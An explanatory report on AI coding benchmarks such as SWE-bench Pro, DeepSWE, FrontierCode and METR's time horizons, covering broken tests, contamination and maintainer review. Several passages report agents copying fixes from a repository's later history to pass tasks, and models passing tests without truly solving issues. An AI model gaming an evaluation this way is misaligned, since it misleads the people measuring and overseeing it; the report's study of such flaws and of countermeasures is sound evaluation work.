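*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the repositories and their fixes are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model. The tests for one Django task require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added the setting in about version 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

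OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the reference solution and up to 15 turns to get details from each model. Other models judged how much each answer revealed and checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models reproduced reference solutions or exact details from some tasks.

The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest contamination. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line Django login fix from a fragment of the issue, but a good programmer could write those two lines from the same fragment. Claude reproduced, word for word, a comment that a fix had removed from the astronomy package Astropy, but the comment was in the old code, so Claude could have reproduced it without being trained on the fix. Gemini's answer is the hardest to explain without contamination, because it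 gave details of the issue and the fix, including the exact line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

These results show that the models had seen some answers, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, especially when the description left out something the tests required. Contamination can therefore hide a flawed test. For example, a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes the Pylint task, though it would probably fail if it had only read the issue.

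An agent can also find the answer during the test. The copies of repositories in SWE-bench Pro contained the project's later history, including the fix, and an agent could retrieve it with ordinary commands. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that this differs from contamination because the model doesn't need to have memorised anything. It also describes how to measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without the later history and comparing the pass rates.

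Datacurve, a start-up with a rival benchmark, looked for this copying in a sample of attempts on Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each copied the fix in more than 12% of attempts. Copying accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied the fix, and Google's Gemini models did in about 1% of attempts. An engineer working on a new bug can't do this, because the fix hasn't been written yet.

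Testers can prevent this kind of copying fairly easily. The research organisation Epoch AI deletes everything in a repository's history after the original issue and cuts off network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Contamination is harder to deal with, because nobody can delete an answer from a model's memory as easily.

### OpenAI withdraws its support for SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had found some contamination in Pro too, but less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution from memory. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in mid-2026, after an audit of Pro.

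For the audit, OpenAI first used an automated filter that compared the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. The filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI then reviewed those in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and examined each repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

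Pro had some of the same flaws as Verified, including overly strict tests and requirements that appeared only in the tests. Some task descriptions were misleading. The Decoder reports that in one task from the library catalogue Open Library, the description called for a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

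If 30% of the tasks are broken, as estimated, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. At least 10 points of the 80.3% score therefore came from broken tasks. The model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, but only about 512 were sound, so at least 75 of its passes were on broken tasks. The minimum is about 8 points using the AI agents' count of broken tasks and about 14 using the engineers' count. For Claude Opus 5.5's reported score of 89.9%, the 30% estimate gives a minimum of about 20 points.

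A model may deserve its pass on a broken task, since it may have written good code that happened to satisfy an unreasonable test. Weak tests can explain only some of these passes. By the engineers' count, a model that scored 80.3% passed at least 105 broken tasks, and weak tests were the main problem in only about 69. On the others, at least 36 or so, the model had to meet a requirement that was missing, misleading or needlessly specific, whether by luck, good guessing, memory or copying.

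Other audits also found many flaws, although they counted them differently. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a revised version from October that removes 89 of the 731 tasks and repairs another 391, together 66% of the original benchmark. In 22 tasks, the instructions gave away details of the tests or the solution. A task can need repair without having produced wrong results, which probably explains much of the difference between 66% and OpenAI's 30%.

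Datacurve tried to measure how often Pro's tests gave the wrong result. It took 30 random tasks, had ten combinations of model and settings attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge the patches. According to VentureBeat, the tests wrongly rejected 24% and wrongly accepted 8.5%. These appear to be shares of all attempts, since they add up to the overall error rate of about a third. If so, the tests understated the models' true pass rate by about 15 percentage points. The sample was small, the judge was a language model, and Datacurve had a competing product to promote.

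That balance also can't hold for the strongest models. When a model scores 80.3%, the tests have rejected fewer than 20% of its patches, so they can't have wrongly rejected 24%. As scores rise, undeserved passes matter more relative to wrongful rejections. The same flaws that understated models' abilities in 2025 could therefore overstate those of the best models in late 2026.

The instructions in Pro may also have lowered models' scores. They told agents not to modify any of the tests, and many agents responded by not writing new ones either, though writing tests is a normal way to check one's work. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and ran new tests in 28% of its attempts on Pro, and GPT-5.4 did so in 18%. On Datacurve's benchmark, which had no such instruction, both did so more than 80% of the time.

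### Tasks written from scratch

Datacurve released a benchmark called DeepSWE in May 2026. It has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. Epoch AI explains that people wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are much less likely to have seen the answers in training. People also wrote the hidden tests, which check what the software does, regardless of the names used in its code. Agents work without internet access, and their copy of the repository doesn't include later commits.

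*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes a task to extend a small programming language called ABS so that programmers can take, for example, every second item from a list. The tasks' instructions are typically less than half as long as those in Pro, but the reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 in Pro. Giving short instructions for a large change is closer to how someone might hand work to a colleague.

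Models that had looked similar scored further apart on the new tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, scored 39% on Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 led on DeepSWE with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June because some models had been copying fixes from the project history.

By autumn, the best scores were somewhat higher. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists 79.0% for Meta's Muse Wonder Full, 77.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 74.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Each company ran the test on its own model. On Datacurve's leaderboard, which uses the same set-up for every model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first in late September with 74.1%. These scores are average success rates over several attempts at each task, so a model that scores 75% may solve a task on one attempt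 and fail it on another.

DeepSWE has no tasks in C++ or Java, two of the most widely used languages, and few that involve tracking down a bug or reorganising existing code. All its repositories are popular public projects, whose code may be tidier than a typical company's private code. Datacurve also had to remove unreliable tests in a June update, within weeks of the benchmark's release, although *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that this barely changed the scores or the ranking.

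Terminal-Bench is broader than a repository benchmark, testing agents at a command line on tasks in software, security, science, hardware and other fields. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks and allows up to eight hours for each. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first with 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. These differences are too small to mean much. On a separate leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 64.8%, with a margin of error of 3.1 points.

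Terminal-Bench shows how much a score depends on the choice of tasks. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but only 33.8% on version 3.0, which had harder tasks. The later rise to 67.2% on version 4.0 isn't all due to better models, because the benchmark's team also changed the time limits, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight.

Hand-written tasks need repairs too. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 needed fixing. In some, the instructions didn't match the tests, and in others the limits were too tight for valid solutions to finish. That is 31%, almost the same share that OpenAI found broken in Pro. The Terminal-Bench team now treats its benchmark as software that needs regular maintenance. It publishes numbered updates and specifies whether each one requires new attempts or only regrading of the old ones.

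| Benchmark | Tasks | Flaws found | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | About 82 tasks, among 138 audited | 95.5% (June 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 200 to 249 tasks | 89.9% (by October 2026, reported by the company) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 | Unreliable tests, removed in June 2026 | 79.0% (October 2026, reported by the company) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 19 tasks fixed for this version | 67.2% (November 2026) |

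### How much of the progress could be false?

The flaws are too small to account for the whole rise in scores. The best score on Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. Broken tasks make up about 30% of the benchmark, so even going from failing all of them to passing all of them would add only 30 points. At least 27 points must have come from sound tasks. Some of those gains may be due to contamination or copying, but GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro, and Datacurve found no case of it copying.

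DeepSWE is stronger evidence, because people wrote its tasks from scratch and the agents can't look up a fix. GPT-5.5 completed 70% of the tasks when the benchmark came out, so it can do more than reproduce old patches. The higher scores from the autumn are weaker evidence of this, because Datacurve published all the tasks and the agents' attempts in May, and later models may have trained on them. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real-world ability, but that conclusion is about one benchmark and doesn't apply to coding agents in general.

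Even when the tasks are sound, a high score covers only the middle of an engineer's job, and a project might still reject code that passes the tests. Companies have begun to report results on whether projects would accept the code. The table of scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, omits both Verified and Pro and starts with FrontierCode, which grades whether a maintainer would merge the patch.

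## Would a project's maintainers accept the code that passes the tests?

Maintainers would often reject code that passes the tests, at least when it came from the models of 2024 and 2025. METR had maintainers review patches that had passed the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified, and concluded that they would have refused to merge about half, even after adjusting for how strictly the same maintainers judged human work. FrontierCode, the benchmark at the top of Anthropic's November table, tests newer models on harder tasks. The best published score on its current version is 49.1%.

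### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For the study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The tasks were small, and the human solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines of code on average.

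METR put each patch in a private copy of the repository as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the patch on GitHub much as they would any other pull request, either accepting it or requesting changes and giving a reason. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it, because METR had mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged.

Some conditions favoured the models. METR removed debugging files that the agents had left behind, and it asked the maintainers not to insist on new tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. But the projects' usual automatic checks didn't work on the old copies, so the maintainers had to rely on METR's statement that the patches had passed the tests.

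METR counted every patch that failed the hidden tests as a rejection, without showing most of them to a maintainer. This could have led it to reject correct patches, since OpenAI's audit found many tests in Verified that can reject correct code. But when maintainers reviewed 31 of the failing patches, covering 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Both findings can be right, because a test that could reject correct code still gives the right result when the model's patch is wrong.

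### How 34% becomes 50%

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Many of the rejections were probably over details, since the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for human patches. If the maintainers would accept 34 of a model's 100 patches, its adjusted score is 34% ÷ 68%, or 50%. A model with an adjusted score of 100% would do as well as the human patches, but the maintainers would still reject about a third of its work. The test scores don't need this correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

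After the adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on a little under 60% of the tasks, and that maintainers would have merged its patch on a little over 20%, or about a third after the adjustment.

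The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch over taste as a good human one. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting patches that the maintainer thought were at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it. The models' scores under this standard were still only about half their test scores, so maintainers' pickiness about final details can't explain the whole gap.

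### Why maintainers turned patches down

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches were badly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's standards. Others broke something else in the repository, and some didn't properly fix the issue. The hidden tests are meant to catch the last two problems, so those are failures of the tests as well as of the model.

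Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its patches passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models, so two models with similar test scores can leave a maintainer with different amounts of work.

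METR found what it considers weak evidence that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Without GPT-5, which didn't have the top score when it was released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, which is a larger problem for comparing them with people. A human developer usually submits a patch, reads the maintainer's comments and revises it. The human patches in the study had already been revised this way, so METR was comparing first drafts with finished work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models couldn't write code that maintainers would merge.

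The study also includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. It would therefore be a mistake to halve Claude Mythos 5's 95.5% score on Verified to estimate how much of its code a maintainer would merge. The ratio between merge rate and score varied among the five models in the study, and nobody has measured it for Mythos 5.

### Merges in everyday use

Maintainers accept a much larger share of the pull requests that agents submit in practice. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 of these pull requests on GitHub, and projects had merged about 71% of them. The rate was 83% for OpenAI's Codex, 65% for Cursor, 59% for Claude Code, 54% for Devin and 43% for GitHub's Copilot. Codex accounted for almost two-thirds of the pull requests, and the merge rate for the other four agents combined was about 51%.

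These figures are a poor guide to which agent is best, because people give different agents different work and merge rates vary widely by type of work. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make software faster. A developer who checks an agent's work before opening a pull request will also have fewer rejections than one who lets the agent open it directly.

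A merge also doesn't prove that somebody read the code carefully. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared pull requests meant to speed up software. Projects merged 57% of those from agents and 65% of those from people. Half of the agents' merged pull requests went in within about two minutes, which is hardly enough time to review a change, while the median for people was more than two and a half hours. Presumably many of the developers who merged agents' code that quickly had already looked at it, or were merging their own agent's work into their own project.

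Projects may also reject a fix for reasons that have little to do with its code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 bug fixes and identified 12 reasons why projects closed some of them without merging, including failing tests, incomplete fixes, and problems of timing and workflow.

Another way to judge merged code is to check whether it needs repair later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and compared them with human ones in the same repositories. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. For example, if 10% of human merges needed a fix, about 15% of agent merges would. The same agent made about 70% of those fixes. The pull requests that later needed a fix looked much like the others when they were merged, so a more careful review might not have caught them.

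### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Cognition, which makes Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task. An agent receives a description of the work, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the project's guidelines on testing and style.

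For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some as *blocking criteria*, which a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that misses any of these, such as one that breaks an existing feature, scores zero even if the code is well written. A patch that meets every blocking criterion passes, and its score is the weighted share of the whole list that it satisfies. If it loses 20 points out of 100 because the code is hard to read, it scores 80%.

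Hidden tests check whether the software behaves correctly, as in SWE-bench. Other commands check that it still builds and follows the project's formatting rules. FrontierCode also limits which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add, because a maintainer who asked for a bug fix may not want to review a rewrite of the surrounding code.

The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, unfixed code, where they should fail. In the dental software, a test for double booking should fail on a version that lets two patients take the same slot. If it passes there, it can't detect the fault. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, found that the accompanying tests passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 merged fixes. That share is probably higher than for ordinary bugs, because slow code can still give the right answer, so a test has to measure speed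 to detect the problem.

FrontierCode uses language models to grade qualities such as readability and, on some tasks, to check that the agent changed only the relevant part of a file. It also uses them to adjust the tests to fit the agent's code, so that a correct patch doesn't fail because a function has a different name. This would solve the naming problem in SWE-bench Verified's Pylint task, but a model that rewrites a test could accidentally remove the part that would have caught a mistake.

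Each task's author tests the criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid solution that differs from the official one and checking that it passes. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to make sure that better ones score higher. A Cognition researcher reviews every task.

### A warning message in two halves

One published task, from the C++ program jsonschema, shows how strict the criteria can be. The agent had to write a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the code. The maintainer wanted the function to add the word "warning" to a message and always send it to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems.

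Some warnings are several lines long. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, which in simplified form looks like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and sent the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
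std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test that checks only the output gives the same result for both. They would behave differently if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to save warnings in a file. The first version would save the whole message, while the second would save only the first line and print the rest on the screen. Whoever made the change would have to find every warning written the second way.

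The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so Opus 4.8 scored zero for a patch that worked. The objection is fair, and many maintainers would raise it. But in a real review they would leave one comment, and the agent could probably correct the code in a minute or two. FrontierCode, like METR's study, measures whether the first submission is good enough to merge, not how much work a rejected submission still needs.

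### Scores on three versions

Version 1.0 had three sets of tasks. Extended contained all 150 tasks, Main the 100 hardest and Diamond the 50 hardest. Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three at launch, with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

The overlap between the sets implies that Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and about 55% on the middle 50. These figures are approximate because Cognition ran each model at several settings and reported the best result for each set. Someone could honestly say that the same model writes mergeable code nearly all the time or hardly ever, depending on which 50 tasks they meant.

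The Diamond record lasted one day. Wu, Cognition's chief executive, announced that Claude Fable 5 had raised it from 13.4% to 29.3%.

By September, Cognition was using version 1.1, which kept Main and Extended. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, this version lets agents use the internet but gives zero to any attempt that unfairly looks up the solution. Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 54.6% on Main, 20 points more than Opus 4.8 scored in June, but some of the difference may be due to the rule changes rather than a better model.

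Version 2.0 of FrontierCode came out on 27 October with larger tasks and stricter grading. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than in version 1.1. The tasks come from more repositories, include security fixes, and have 43% more blocking criteria. Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

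| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1, Main | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
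| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The lower scores on version 2.0 don't mean that the models got worse, because a patch has to meet every blocking criterion, and adding criteria can by itself lower a score considerably. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, about 60% of its patches pass with ten criteria and only about 49% with 14.

But the drop varied widely between models. Opus 5.5 lost 9 points and Kimi K3 lost more than 26. Among the eight models tested on both versions, the gap between the best and the worst grew from under 11 points on version 1.1 to almost 28 on version 2.0. A company choosing a model from the older scores might have thought the choice hardly mattered.

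### What a score of 13.4% means

*FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, which sells a tool for producing pull requests, claims that maintainers would reject 86.6% of Opus 4.8's pull requests. That figure is 100% minus the model's Diamond score of 13.4%. But the score is an average mark, and a patch that passes can earn less than full marks, so 86.6% is not a rejection rate.

Suppose a model submits ten patches. Eight miss a blocking criterion and score zero, and the other two pass with scores of 60% and 74%. The average score is 13.4%, but the pass rate is 20%, so 80% of the patches failed, not 86.6%. The pass rate is never lower than the average score, and the two are equal only if every passing patch earns full marks.

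The difference between score and pass rate may be small. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on Extended with a pass rate of 57.6% (Cognition, 2026), so its passing patches earned about 93% of the marks on average. If the same was true of Opus 4.8 on Diamond, its pass rate there was about 14%. By the same reasoning, Fable 5.2 probably passes slightly more than half the time on version 2.0, although passing patches may earn lower marks on larger tasks.

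Hyrax's other mistakes matter more. The 13.4% covers only the 50 hardest tasks, so it isn't a rejection rate for AI pull requests in general. It was also out of date when Hyrax published the post on 24 June. The post listed Opus 4.8 as the leader, but Fable 5 had more than doubled Opus 4.8's score two weeks earlier. Hyrax also wrote that the progress needed to make such code trustworthy was not "imminent".

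### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Cognition designed version 2.0 partly to test whether agents can work out what a user wants from incomplete instructions. It contrasts its tasks with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that asks for a faster version of a tool for comparing networks. Engineers seldom get instructions as complete as the ones for that task, which specify the unusual inputs the code must handle, the features it can omit, and how the hidden tests will measure speed.

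In most projects, maintainers also expect developers to reuse existing code where they can, follow the project's conventions and write tests that would catch a real bug, but they don't repeat these expectations in every request. For example, the maintainer of the dental software asked the engineer to use the existing date-handling routine, which wasn't mentioned in the issue.

Version 2.0 emphasizes what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a user might report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in another. Suppose the dental clinic complains about offers going out at five in the morning, and the appointment reminders have the same time zone fault. An agent that fixes only the offers has done what the clinic asked, but patients will still get reminders by text too early in the morning.

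Cognition says its thoroughness criteria cover only what an agent can be expected to infer. For example, an agent can find the date-handling routine by searching the code. OpenAI found that SWE-bench tests also demanded things the instructions left out, but an agent working in the Pylint repository had no way to know that a new function should be called `get_annotation`. Cognition's rule is sensible, but maintainers could disagree about what counts as obvious, and outsiders can't check most of their decisions because the tasks are private.

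### How far to trust Cognition's benchmark

Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for companies to train models on them, but it also prevents the kind of audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench Pro. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over Pro in grading accuracy. In one place they describe this as a lower rate of accepting bad patches, and in another as fewer errors both in accepting bad patches and in rejecting good ones. Outsiders can't check which description is right. Epoch AI also lists FrontierCode scores, but it takes them from Cognition's data, so they aren't an independent check.

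Using a language model as a judge is less worrying for the pass rate than for the score, to the extent that the blocking criteria rely on ordinary tests. Lu and colleagues prefer ordinary tests for correctness and use a model mainly for softer qualities such as readability. Still, a judge that gives higher scores to a certain style of code could favour some models over others, and a difference of two or three points between models may not mean much.

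FrontierCode also lacks the human baseline that makes METR's results easier to interpret. Lu and colleagues published no score for engineers working under the same rules, and a good engineer might score well below 100%. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition kept finding subtle faults in the merged code, including a security hole in one case. Some patches that maintainers accepted would therefore probably fail the benchmark.

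Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells Devin and trains models. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that its new model scored within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 at a much lower cost. Seven weeks later, SWE-2 scored less than half as much on version 2.0 and came sixth of the eight models. A company trying to make its own model look good would not have published that result. But Cognition also offers other companies' models inside Devin, so it can make money whichever model scores best.

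Cognition also benefits if customers believe that a good model isn't enough without a product built around it, so it has a commercial reason to say that agentic software engineering "remains far from solved". According to Cognition, models struggle to work out what users want and to foresee the long-term effects of their changes, so people have to step in. The statement is still striking from the company that launched "the first AI software engineer" in 2024, and Cognition's experience with Devin's customers gives it evidence that few others have.

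Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, helped create FrontierCode. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story that promotes Claude Fable 5, he describes the model as the first Claude model he would trust to leave running overnight. Trusting an agent to work overnight is compatible with needing to review its pull request in the morning.

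## How large a task can an AI agent finish on its own?

The best AI agents of late 2026 succeed about half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person a working week, when the instructions are clear and the result can be checked automatically. They do much worse on the real assignments that researchers at OpenAI give them. They are also weaker on work where nobody can quickly tell whether the result is good.

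The one-week figure is a time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's latest results. The new task set includes some more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results, citing The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have reached about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week falls between Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026, 24 hours and more than 100 hours.

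Progress used to be slower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), which introduced the measure, put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes between five and six doublings. The two publications are 20 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, although METR changed its tasks in between. At that rate the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, compared with roughly threefold at the old rate.

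### Timing people, then testing models

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR used 228 tasks to produce its time horizon estimates up to May 2026. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. The easiest are as simple as looking up a fact, and harder ones include training a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories.

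METR first recruits software engineers, typically about four per task, and times their attempts. It averages the times of those who succeeded using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow person. If three engineers take two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is four hours and 40 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

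The models then attempt the same tasks without help, typically eight times each, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) turns these results into a horizon by fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to four is as big a step as going from four hours to 16.

Suppose a model attempts three tasks eight times each. It passes the one-hour task six times, the four-hour task four times and the 16-hour task twice. Its odds of success are therefore 3 to 1, then even, then 1 to 3, so they fall by a factor of three whenever the task gets four times as long. Extending the pattern in both directions gives this curve:

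| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 hour | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The model's 50% time horizon is four hours. In METR's formula, the chance of success *p* on a task that takes people a time *t* is:

```
p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In the example, *h* is four hours and *b* is about 0.79. Real results never fit the curve exactly, so METR chooses the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

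The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the example model reaches on tasks of about 42 minutes, compared with four hours for a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found a similar ratio, with 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

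### A week-long task and a week of work

A model's horizon describes its average success on a particular collection of tasks, so a model with a one-week horizon won't necessarily finish a given week of an engineer's work even half the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at one task either all passed or all failed 83% of the time. If every attempt were an independent draw at the fitted probability, this would happen about 60% of the time. So when a model succeeds on half of the week-long tasks, it can do some of them nearly every time and others hardly ever. A company whose work resembles the tasks the model hardly ever finishes would get little benefit from trying again.

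An engineer's week also seldom consists of one task. Suppose a model has a 40-hour horizon and the same slope as in the example. It would have about a 78% chance of finishing a task that takes a person eight hours, so it would finish about four out of five such tasks. In METR's tests, a scoring program identifies the failure. At the dental software company, somebody would have to check all five results to find it, unless the company already had tests that could.

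Most importantly, the tasks come with instructions and a fixed way of judging success. In the clinic story, the engineer phoned the receptionist and learned that he wanted something other than what he had asked for. A time horizon doesn't measure the work of finding out what someone wants.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that models had fairly similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and operating it, partly because of poor perception. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for physically making coffee at about two minutes. These figures are old by now, but the screen-use result is relevant to programming because an engineer who builds a booking page has to look at it and click through it.

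Even within programming, longer or more expensive tasks aren't always harder for models. Each task in SWE-Lancer has a price, which should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need. OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and the models' success rate. The METR note doesn't explain why.

The horizon doesn't measure how long the model takes or how much it costs to run. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

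### Tasks without a quick check

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press reports disagree about the first task. Faisal's article says that no model "cleared the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. But it also quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. METR's rating is the better guide. By that rating, models improved noticeably in a year but have only just become acceptable at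 this work.

Neither task is software engineering, but designing a test of an AI system is like designing software in that the designer has to decide what matters and may not find out for months whether the decision was right. Models probably lag at such work partly because companies train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success in earlier attempts. Such training is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear.

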